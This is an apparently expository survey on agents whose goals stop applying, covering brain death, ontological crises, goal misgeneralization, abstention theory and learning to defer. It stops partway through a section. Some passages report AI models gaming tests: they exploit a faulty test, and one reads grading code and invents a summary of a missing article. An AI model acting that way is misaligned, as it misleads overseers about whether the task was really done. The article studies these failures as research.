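# When a goal stops applying: abstaining, deferring and optimizing less

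## What it means for a goal to stop applying

An agent is a person or a machine that acts to achieve a goal, and every goal depends on concepts. A doctor's duty to keep patients alive depends on a concept of death, and a heating system's target depends on a concept of temperature. People settle what these concepts mean using the cases they know. A new case may be *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the cases on which the agent trained or for which its designers specified the goal. The goal may then imply no particular action, several conflicting actions, or one clear action that nobody wants. Decision theory and research on artificial intelligence (AI) offer several incompatible accounts of what the agent should do in such cases. Doctors faced a version of this problem in the mid-twentieth century.

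### How "dead" came to need a definition

For most of history, doctors could establish death from the absence of breath and pulse. It made no practical difference whether death was defined by the failure of the heart or of the brain, because a stopped heart starves the brain of blood, and a destroyed brain no longer drives the breathing on which the heart depends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains that the traditional test presumed the two always failed together, which stopped being true when mechanical ventilation arrived in the 1950s. A patient could then have a beating heart and a brain that would never work again.

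In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death" (Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*). The committee argued that a stopped heart used to be an accurate enough sign of death, because the brain died within minutes, but that this was no longer true with modern resuscitation. Its bedside tests instead required no response even to intense pain, no movement or spontaneous breathing (including during three minutes off the ventilator), and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the result. Doctors were to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs as causes.

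Courts had been slower to see a problem. Beecher and colleagues recount an Arkansas case about a couple in a 1957 car accident. The husband died at the scene, and his wife died after 17 days in a coma. A petitioner argued that they had died together because both had lost the power to will at the same instant. The state's supreme court dismissed the argument without hearing the medical evidence, reasoning that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

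The ventilator was only part of the reason the committee adopted a brain-based criterion for death. Its members also gave practical reasons: the burden on families and hospitals, the need for beds, and disputes over obtaining organs for transplantation. *A change of heart and a change of mind?*, a historical study of the committee's files, questions the idea that technology by itself created brain-dead bodies, and finds that researchers disputed and negotiated many features of the condition through the 1960s. The older heart-based criterion remained in use alongside the new one. The model American statute of the early 1980s, quoted in *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation*, counts a person as dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the brain have irreversibly ceased. The committee's decision therefore concerned one new kind of patient, on whom the two tests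 gave opposite results.

That decision has never been entirely secure. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) argues that the drafters left out how the two tests relate so that every state would accept the statute. An attempt to revise it began in 2020 and stalled in 2023 without a consensus. Doctors declared Jahi McMath dead twice, on neurological grounds under California law in 2013 and on circulatory grounds under New Jersey law in 2018.

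### When the model behind the goal changes

A machine can get into a similar position by learning more. Many agents plan with an internal model that lists the possible states of the world and predicts how actions lead from one to the next. A programmer can write the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the model. If the agent later replaces the model with a better one, the utility function still refers to the old states. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's inventory of what exists.

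In one example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five squares, and nobody has specified the value of any of them. It is obvious to a person that the agent should stand at the right end, but it is difficult to get a machine to reach that answer by a general procedure.

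De Blanc's procedure translates between the models. The agent has an old model $O_0$, a new model $O_1$, and a utility function $U$ defined on $O_0$. It looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state of $O_1$ to a probability distribution over states of $O_0$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states under that distribution, written $U \circ \phi$.

The hard part is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names their states carry, and pairs it with a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, that runs the other way and need not be an exact inverse. The test of a good pair is that each model can stand in for the other. Start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict the effect of an action $x$, and translate the prediction back. The result should come close to what the new model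 predicts directly:

$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x$$

Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are the tables of transition probabilities for action $x$ in the old and new models. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. A search program then adjusts the two maps to make the total mismatch small. On the corridor, the best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The right end received a utility of 1, and every other square received 0.

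This case is easy because a corridor of five squares has nearly the same structure as a corridor of four. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would be too slow for large models. Even with faster computers, comparing structures can show that an old concept has two good successors, but not which of them people care about. The Harvard committee could not have used a map based on structure to decide whether "dead" should refer to the loss of heart function or of brain function.

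Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the broader term *model splintering*. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview for a podcast on AI alignment, he defines it as the breakdown of "the features or the concepts on which you built your goals". Cases lie on a continuum, with a change of physics at one end and a car in a new colour at the other, where the question of whether it is still a car has a single trivial answer. Temperature falls somewhere between. The everyday idea of hot and cold led directly to both the physicist's quantity, defined through energy and entropy, and the neuroscientist's account of what heat feels like.

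### Three ways for a goal to fail

Four terms help distinguish the failures. The *true goal* is what an agent's designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. A *proxy* is the measurable objective they give the agent instead. A *reading* is one way to extend a goal to new cases while fitting everything known about the familiar ones. A *default action* is what happens when an agent declines to choose.

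An *undefined goal* assigns no value to the new case because a concept in the goal has no counterpart there. De Blanc imagines an agent that has been taught classical physics and has the goal of holding a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers specified in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum model of the world, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly delimited objects. The new model may not refer to atoms at all, which would leave the goal undefined.

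An *ambiguous goal* instead has several readings, which agree on all familiar cases and conflict on the new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced such goals. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If the object is always a red cross, "reach the red thing" and "reach the cross" earn the same reward. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, testing 276 pairings, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

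These preferences were also fairly consistent, although nothing in the training had rewarded a consistent order. Brown and Young scored every object using three quarters of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining pairings, excluding near-ties. The experiment covers one small world and one type of network, and the strong preference for crosses probably reflects that network's biases. Still, from the outside, an agent like this looks just like one whose designers intended the interpretation it happened to pick.

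More training may not break the tie between two goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". They prove that if the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the margin of error the training tolerates, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) passes the training and still goes for the corner after deployment. They do not prove that training will find such a policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. This is usually called goal misgeneralization. Abdel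 Sadek and colleagues call the corner a "proxy goal", but the designers never asked for it, so in the terms used here it is a rival reading.

A *decoupled proxy* is still well defined but no longer tracks the true goal. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models programming problems with automatic tests, one of which expected a wrong output. Passing the tests is ordinarily good evidence that a program is correct, but here only an incorrect program could pass them all. The models saw the expected and actual output of each test after every attempt, and in the default version they could quit without submitting code. All the leading models tested, which date from 2025, exploited flaws like the faulty test at least sometimes in most of the study's eight settings.

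*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets out a formal version. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Someone then optimizes a new policy $\pi$ for the proxy. Reward hacking has occurred if the new policy earns less true reward than the reference policy did:

$$J(\pi, R_{\text{true}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{true}})$$

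where $J$ is the expected reward. The correlation describes behaviour under the reference policy only. Optimization can take the agent to places that the reference policy seldom visits, and the correlation may not hold there.

Which kind of failure a case counts as can depend on what one takes the true goal to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which all death is brain death and a stopped heart was only ever a proxy for it. On that view, the proxy failed when ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had died. Someone who thinks the old concept of death never settled whether such a patient is dead will say that "dead" was always ambiguous.

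### Why an undefined goal does not stop the software

Some programs halt when their goal becomes undefined, and others keep running. Halting is a behaviour like any other, so a program halts only if its code makes it halt.

Suppose a planner scores its options one by one and keeps the best so far. If the programmer treats a missing score as zero, every outcome that the goal cannot evaluate counts as neutral, and so ranks above any known loss. If the missing score is instead the special value "not a number", the common standard for computer arithmetic treats no number as greater or less than it. The planner will then skip the unscored options, unless one of them comes first in the list, in which case the planner keeps it whatever follows. A neural network that estimates scores has no missing values, because it returns a number for any input, even when that number is meaningless.

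Other parts of the system may also keep running. A routine that gathers data or frees up memory is not checked against the top-level goal at every step, so it can keep steering behaviour after that goal no longer favours any outcome over another. An agent without preferences has no preference for a quiet shutdown either, so a designer who wants a quiet shutdown has to build it in as the default action.

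In a simple test, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a set of tasks, each described in its own file, and left one file empty. The prompt said that the grading code would only loosely check that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found that the article it had to summarize was missing, read the grading code, and invented a summary. The task had no content, but the requirement for a correctly formatted answer still applied, and this was enough to make the model produce one.

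### A small table of readings and plans

A small table with invented numbers can show the choice facing an agent with an ambiguous goal. The goal has two readings, R1 and R2, which give the same results in every familiar case, but in the present case each plan's value differs between them. The agent gives R1 a probability of 0.8 and R2 a probability of 0.2.

| Option | Score if R1 is right | Score if R2 is right |
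|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | −20 |
| Plan B | −20 | 10 |
| Plan C | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | reveals the right reading, costs 1 | reveals the right reading, costs 1 |

Suppose the agent does not ask and maximizes its expected score, the average of the scores weighted by probability. Plan A's expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Plan C's is 3, and plan B and waiting both do worse than that. The agent picks A and accepts a one in five chance of scoring −20. If the goal were undefined, the cells would be blank. With a decoupled proxy, the agent might see only the first column when the true scores were in the second.

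An agent whose goal has stopped applying has five broad alternatives to carrying on as before. It can abstain, declining to act and falling back on a default such as waiting. It can defer, leaving the decision to someone else, usually a person. It can plan for the worst case, choosing the option whose worst plausible result is least bad. It can pursue its objective less hard, as a quantilizer does by picking at random from the better actions among those people usually take. Or it can try to work out what the goal now means, which Armstrong calls concept extrapolation.

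## Abstaining: classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most classifiers must label every input, but a *selective classifier* may abstain and leave the case to a person or a more expensive test. The theory of when to abstain provides the most exact argument for abstention, because some of its guarantees hold even when the new inputs look nothing like the ones the classifier was trained on. All of these guarantees assume that every input has a right label, but an agent with an unclear goal may have no right answer to find.

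### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$. Let $p$ be the probability of the most probable label, given the input. If the classifier answers with that label, its expected cost is $1-p$, and no other label would do better. Abstaining costs $c$ for certain. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if $1-p \le c$, which gives the rule:

$$\text{answer only if } p \ge 1-c$$

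Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this as the optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system. If the loss from abstaining is $c = 0.1$, the classifier should answer only when its best label has a probability of at least 0.9. Answering has an expected loss of 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and 0.2 when it is 0.8. With only two labels, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a classifier never needs to abstain if the loss from abstaining is 0.5 or more.

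The same arithmetic applies to the choice between plan A and waiting in the earlier table of readings and plans. An error scores 30 points less than success and waiting scores 10 less, so $c$ is 10/30 and the agent should act only if the probability of R1 is at least 2/3. That probability is 0.8, so the agent acts. If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −20, $c$ would fall to 10/110, the threshold would rise to about 0.91, and the agent should wait.

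Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. Suppose that raising $c$ from 0.10 to 0.11 makes the classifier answer a further 2% of all inputs. On each of these, its best label has a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong, so the overall error rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up these increases from $c = 0$ gives the overall error rate without anyone checking an answer. But if the probabilities are wrong, the computed error rate is wrong too, and the calculation gives no sign of it.

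### Coverage and the errors that remain

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two quantities that a designer has to trade off. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the classifier answers. *Selective risk* is the error rate on those cases alone. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the classifier answers input $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then:

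$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

An invented example of 1,000 cases shows the trade-off. The most likely label has probability 0.99 in 600 cases, 0.85 in 300 and 0.6 in 100.

| Policy | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost at $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 91 | 9.1% | 91 |
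| Answer if $p \ge 0.8$ | 90% | 51 | 5.7% | 61 |
| Answer if $p \ge 0.9$ | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 46 |
| Never answer | 0% | 0 | none | 100 |

Chow's rule picks the cheapest policy. It also leaves 400 cases for someone else, most of which the classifier would have got right.

El-Yaniv and Wiener pay special attention to classifiers that never err. Their strategy finds all the classifiers in a given class that label every training example correctly, and answers a new case only if they all agree. If the true rule belongs to the class, it is one of these classifiers, so a unanimous answer must be correct. No other error-free strategy answers more cases. Coverage approaches 100% as training examples accumulate if the class is finite, but it can be zero if the class is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a problem where this happens with linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight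 line or a flat surface.

The classifiers that fit the training data are much like the readings of an ambiguous goal, which agree on familiar cases but may conflict on a new one. Requiring the classifiers to be unanimous also has an advantage over Chow's rule, because it uses no probabilities. A unanimous answer is correct wherever the new case came from, so a change in the inputs can reduce coverage but cannot introduce errors.

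### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar cases

In practice, a classifier must estimate the probabilities in Chow's rule from its training examples. Far from those examples the estimate is an extrapolation, and the same faulty number determines both the answer and whether to give it. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide its confidence between them even when the picture shows an aeroplane. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fixed confidence threshold can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions about when to abstain, because the confidence score contains no information about how unusual the input is.

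Experiments with growing shifts support this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) includes a cancer-detection test with data from a different hospital system. The larger the shift, the worse the classifiers became at separating easy cases from hard ones. Temperature scaling, which rescales all of a classifier's confidence scores by one factor, made the scores more accurate on average but did not improve this separation. Rescaling leaves the order of the cases largely unchanged, and the classifier uses that order to choose which cases to decline. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemini model changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames of each video.

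An adversary can exploit the problem. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) tested SelectiveNet, then a leading selective classifier, on handwritten letters. On lower-case letters like those in its training data, it abstained 21.08% of the time and got 0.02% of its answers wrong. Under a natural shift, where half the test letters were capitals, it abstained far more often and kept its error rate to 0.81%. For an adversarial test, the researchers found letters that a trained classifier had misread and added thousands of near-copies. SelectiveNet's error rate rose to 76.78%, although it abstained only slightly more often than on familiar letters (24.04%).

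### Guarantees for arbitrary test cases

No method that judges each input separately can withstand that attack, because the adversary needs to find only one confident mistake and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner see the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before it decides where to abstain. The inputs may come from any source, including an adversary who knows the classifier. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

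1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same class for a rival that agrees with $h$ on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the test inputs as possible.
3. Abstain wherever $h$ and the rival disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs, until no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs.

The true rule is a possible rival, so if $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, the search would have found a rival that disagreed with it that often, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also rarely abstains on familiar inputs, because every rival agrees with $h$ on all the training examples.

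Both guarantees depend on how flexible the class of classifiers is. The usual measure is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose $d = 10$ and the learner has a million training examples and a million test inputs. With 95% probability, the theorem limits wrong answers to about 6.8% of new test cases and abstentions to about 3.4% of familiar ones. If training and test inputs came from the same distribution, the standard theory would limit errors to below 0.1% without abstaining. The theorem's two limits shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do substantially better, so most of the gap from the standard theory is unavoidable.

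The theorem cannot limit abstentions on the test inputs themselves, because if those inputs are all of a new kind, the right decision may be to decline them all.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, go back to Chow's fixed price for abstaining and get a better bound. Let $P$ be the distribution of training inputs and $Q$ that of test inputs. The *statistical distance* between them, $|P-Q| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the expected loss per test case satisfies:

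$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \;\le\; c\,|P-Q| + \frac{2d \log_2 3n}{n}$$

The fraction is the usual bound for learning without any shift, so the shift adds only $c$ times the distance. If $c = 0.1$ and the distance is 0.3, as when 30% of the test cases come from a region that the training data missed, the shift adds 0.03. With $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the usual term is also about 0.03, for a total of 0.06. With ten times the data, the total falls to 0.034. Abstaining on everything would give a loss of 0.1, and answering everything could give a loss of 0.3 or more if the classifier got all the new cases wrong. At a distance of 1, the shift term alone is 0.1, so the bound is no better than the loss from never answering.

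Kalai and Kanade's algorithm also begins with a classifier $h$ that fits the training labels. Any classifier consistent with those labels could be the true rule. For any proposed pattern of abstentions, the algorithm computes the highest average loss on the actual test inputs across these possibilities, then chooses the pattern that minimizes this worst-case loss. To find the classifier that gives the highest loss, it gives the test inputs the opposite of $h$'s labels, adds many copies of the training examples so that they dominate, and trains a classifier on the mixture. The calculation needs no true labels for the test inputs because it uses the labels that each possible true rule would assign.

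This also explains the bound. One available pattern is to abstain on exactly the cases from the missing region, which would give a loss of 0.03 in the example, plus the usual learning term. The algorithm cannot identify those cases, but it chooses the pattern with the lowest worst-case loss, so its worst case cannot be higher than that of this pattern.

### Unfamiliar inputs and hard ones

A classifier can also have trouble with familiar inputs. A blurred photograph may be a cat or a dog with about equal probability, however many examples of each the classifier has seen. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for declining both kinds of case. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of abstaining on a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering an unfamiliar one, with the remaining weight, $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$, on misclassifying a familiar input. The classifier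 should abstain when:

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})(1-p) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The ratio compares how common the input is among unfamiliar cases with how common it is among familiar ones. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.2$, an ordinary input with $p = 0.95$ and a ratio of 0.1 gives 0.055, so the classifier answers. A hard but familiar input with $p = 0.8$ and the same ratio gives 0.16, so it abstains. An input with $p = 0.99$ and a ratio of 1 gives 0.207, so it abstains again, although Chow's rule at $c = 0.1$ would accept that input. When $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

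The ratio is hard to estimate because a designer may have no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate it from either an existing score for how unusual an input is or a sample of unlabelled inputs from deployment. They prove that the loss from imperfect estimates grows at most in proportion to the estimates' errors.

Their rule also counts every answer to an unfamiliar input as a mistake, which is too strict. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish unfamiliar inputs whose true label is on the classifier's list, such as a cat in an unusual style of picture, from those whose true label is missing, such as the aeroplane. The classifier may well label the cat correctly, but any label it gives the aeroplane is wrong. They therefore judge a selective classifier by its coverage and its errors on the mixture of cases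 it meets.

### Agents that stop midway

An agent takes many actions in a row, and an early mistake can lead it into situations its training never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting and probably gives the strongest recent theory of abstention for agents. The agent learns from demonstrations that show an expert's actions. It also receives recordings of the situations the expert passed through in the new environment, without the actions, such as dashcam footage that shows the road but not the steering commands.

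The agent then follows one policy that fits the demonstrations. It stops as soon as any of several *validators*, which are other policies that also fit the demonstrations, would act differently. The number of validators needed is small and depends on the acceptable failure rate but not on the length of the task. With enough demonstrations and recordings, the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops.

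Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in five simulated environments, where the expert took over whenever the agent stopped. When they made a pendulum 40% heavier, stopping closed 99.8% of the gap between the agent's performance and the expert's, and the agent stopped in only 2.4% of runs in the original environment. For a two-legged walker with its motor torque cut to 40%, stopping closed 51% of the gap. It closed none of the gap when the walker received a single shove at the start, because the situations that followed resembled those in training. The theory also allows the agent to stop in nearly every run if the shift is large, and assumes that an expert can always take over without penalty.

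Even for a simple classifier, finding the rivals may take too much computation. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) compare the task that Goldwasser and colleagues set with an apparently easier one, in which the learner may only accept or reject the whole test set. They prove that an efficient algorithm for either task would yield one for the other. For linear classifiers, this makes both tasks at least as hard as learning arbitrary "or" combinations of "and" conditions, a standard hard problem in learning theory. The obstacle disappears if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. Asking for labels can therefore reduce the computation needed for abstention, as well as settle the cases on which the learner abstains.

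### When there is no right label yet

All these theorems assume a true rule that gives every input its correct label and stays the same from training to test. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this assumption can fail. For a filter that detects illegal images, a new law may change the correct label of an old image, and their model does not cover that.

If the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same, comparing new inputs with old ones does not detect the change. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), after a shift of this kind with a severity of 5%, the system could use fresh labels to bring the share of correct answers back to 0.913, but only by roughly halving its coverage. At a severity of 10%, it abstained on every input.

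When a goal is ambiguous, there may be no new labels to collect. Sometimes the designers know which reading they intend but the agent does not. For example, the mouse learned to run to the corner of the maze, but its designers wanted it to find the cheese. A true rule exists in that case, and the theorems apply as long as the class of rules the learner considers includes it. The case of a brain-dead patient on a ventilator in 1965 may be different. If the concept of death at the time left the case open, neither "alive" nor "dead" was the right label.

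Chow's rule then loses its meaning, because there is no fact for $p$ to be the probability of. $p$ could instead be read as a forecast of what a committee will eventually decide. That forecast is well defined and checkable later, but it answers a different question. An agent that followed it would act whenever the decision was easy to predict, even if it was predictable because hospitals needed beds. Selective risk has the same problem, since nobody can count errors until the labels are settled.

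Guarantees that hold for every rival reading still apply. El-Yaniv and Wiener's argument implies that if all readings of a goal agree on a case, their shared answer will be right whichever reading people adopt. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm limits the worst loss over all classifiers that fit the training labels, so its bound applies to each of them. In the example with $c = 0.1$ and a distance of 0.3, the expected loss is at most 0.06 under any reading people later settle on. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a version of Rejectron that chooses where to abstain without using labels, and they prove that the same choice works for every possible true rule in the class.

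This protection holds only if the eventual decision is a rule that the learner had considered and leaves the familiar cases as they were. The Harvard committee's criterion could meet both requirements, since it mainly concerned a new kind of patient. A law that let each family choose could not, because it might give different labels to two patients in the same medical condition, which no rule based on medical facts can do. Kalai and Kanade also assume that abstaining carries the same penalty under every reading. For the patient on the ventilator, waiting might do little harm under one reading and waste a transplantable organ under another.

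The bound is also an average over many cases, which can matter if one of them is especially important. Suppose that twenty rival readings each dispute a different case and agree with $h$ on the rest. At $c = 0.1$, abstaining on all twenty gives a total loss of 2, while answering them all gives a loss of at most 1, because only one of the rivals can be right. The algorithm therefore answers them all. If that one error would be a disaster, the unanimity rule is safer, since it abstains on all twenty.

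An undefined goal is like the aeroplane picture, whose label is missing from the list, except that here there may be no correct label to add. The ratio in Narasimhan and colleagues' rule is still defined, because it compares inputs and needs no labels. An agent can use it to detect unfamiliar cases, but which cases it detects depends on the features the system records. If a monitor recorded only pulse and breathing, a brain-dead patient on a ventilator would look like any other living patient.

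None of this protects against a decoupled proxy. The theory treats the training labels as the truth, so if the labels come from the proxy, a selective classifier abstains only where it cannot predict the proxy. The models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied were not uncertain about how to pass the faulty test, so a rule for abstaining under uncertainty would have let them submit the wrong program.

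## Deferring: learning from a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

When an agent abstains, someone else has to handle the case. Theories of deferral also model that person, so the agent can weigh how reliable their decisions are and learn from them. The most ambitious results cover agents whose mistakes may be permanent. These results require that the agent recognize unfamiliar situations and that it can ask a *mentor* who knows what to do in them. Both requirements are hardest to meet when a goal has stopped applying.

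### Comparing the model with the expert

Chow's rule charges the same price $c$ for every case that a classifier declines. If the case then goes to an expert, the real price is the chance that the expert gets it wrong, which varies from case to case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the rule with the fewest errors compares the two decision-makers directly. Let $p$ again be the probability of the classifier's best label, $Y$ the right label and $M$ the expert's label. Then:

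$$\text{defer if } \Pr(M = Y \mid x) \ge p$$

If a classifier is 85% sure of its reading of a scan and a radiologist gets such scans right 90% of the time, the classifier should defer. On a harder scan, where the classifier is 60% sure and the radiologist is right 55% of the time, the classifier should answer. Chow's rule with $c = 0.1$ would decline both scans. If the expert's time has a cost, the classifier subtracts that cost from the expert's probability of being right before comparing.

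The system learns when to defer from past cases that record the input, the right label and the expert's label. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more label, which counts as correct in training whenever the expert was right. They also train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In a constructed example, the expert labels the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to fit both groups. The classifier would probably fit neither group if trained alone, but with joint training it can specialize in the smaller group and defer to the expert on the larger one.

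This works only while the records still describe the expert and the inputs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that accounts for time and the expert's recent record. It raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with a simulated expert modelled on a real image annotator whose accuracy dropped partway through. But such a system learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it cannot detect that the expert has recovered.

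Deferral can become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested it on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect the eye disease glaucoma. When the researchers added visual noise, one of the two learned deferral methods became less accurate on the images it kept as it deferred more, because it was deferring images it would have classified correctly and keeping ones it misclassified. Some methods that separately estimate the classifier's uncertainty performed better. On photographs from a different camera, no method classified well enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral.

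### The Heaven or Hell problem

When a classifier makes a mistake, it gets one case wrong and still receives the next. An agent that acts over time also changes the situation it will face next, sometimes permanently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

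Let the rewards be 1 and 0, and suppose the agent takes the first action with probability $p$. If the first action leads to Hell, the agent loses a share $p$ of all future reward on average. If the actions are swapped, it loses a share $1-p$. One of these shares is at least a half, so every agent does badly in at least one of the two worlds. More experience cannot help, because the first informative observation comes after the irreversible choice.

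Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, for example because the environment resets periodically. Another approach allows for permanent errors but compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state. By that measure, an agent in Hell, where every action is equally bad, is doing perfectly. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms designed to meet this standard in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. Plaut and colleagues class the reward guarantees of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent with this approach, although that agent also asks a mentor for help.

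### An agent that asks in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that gets a single run of $T$ steps, with no resets and no prior knowledge of its environment. At each step, the agent observes the current state and decides whether to query the mentor. If it does, it sees the action the mentor would take in that state. Either way, it then acts, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent never observes a reward.

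*Regret* measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $G_{\text{agent}}$ be the agent's total reward over the $T$ steps, and $G_{\text{mentor}}$ the total the mentor would collect on a separate run from the same start. Then:

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{mentor}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{agent}}]$$

Because the two runs are separate, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of $T-1$. The agent should keep both its regret and its number of queries growing more slowly than $T$, so that it does nearly as well as the mentor on average and asks for help less and less often.

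Since an agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice, it has to apply what it learned in one state to others. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that permits this *local generalization*. Each state is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, $\pi^m(s)$ is the action the mentor would take in state $s$, and $P(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. For some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$:

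$$\lVert P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \rVert \le L\, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The left side is the statistical distance used in Kalai and Kanade's bound. It compares two actions taken in state $s$, the mentor's action for $s$ and the mentor's action for $s'$. If $L = 2$ and the states are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from $s'$ changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.02. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

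The agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a rule for asking:

1. The learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through the states where it asked because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold $\epsilon$, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also queries the mentor at random every so often, to keep training the learner.

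A nearby state counts in favour of an action only if the mentor took that action there. If the mentor braked in every nearby state, the agent will still ask before it accelerates.

### Why regret and queries both stay low

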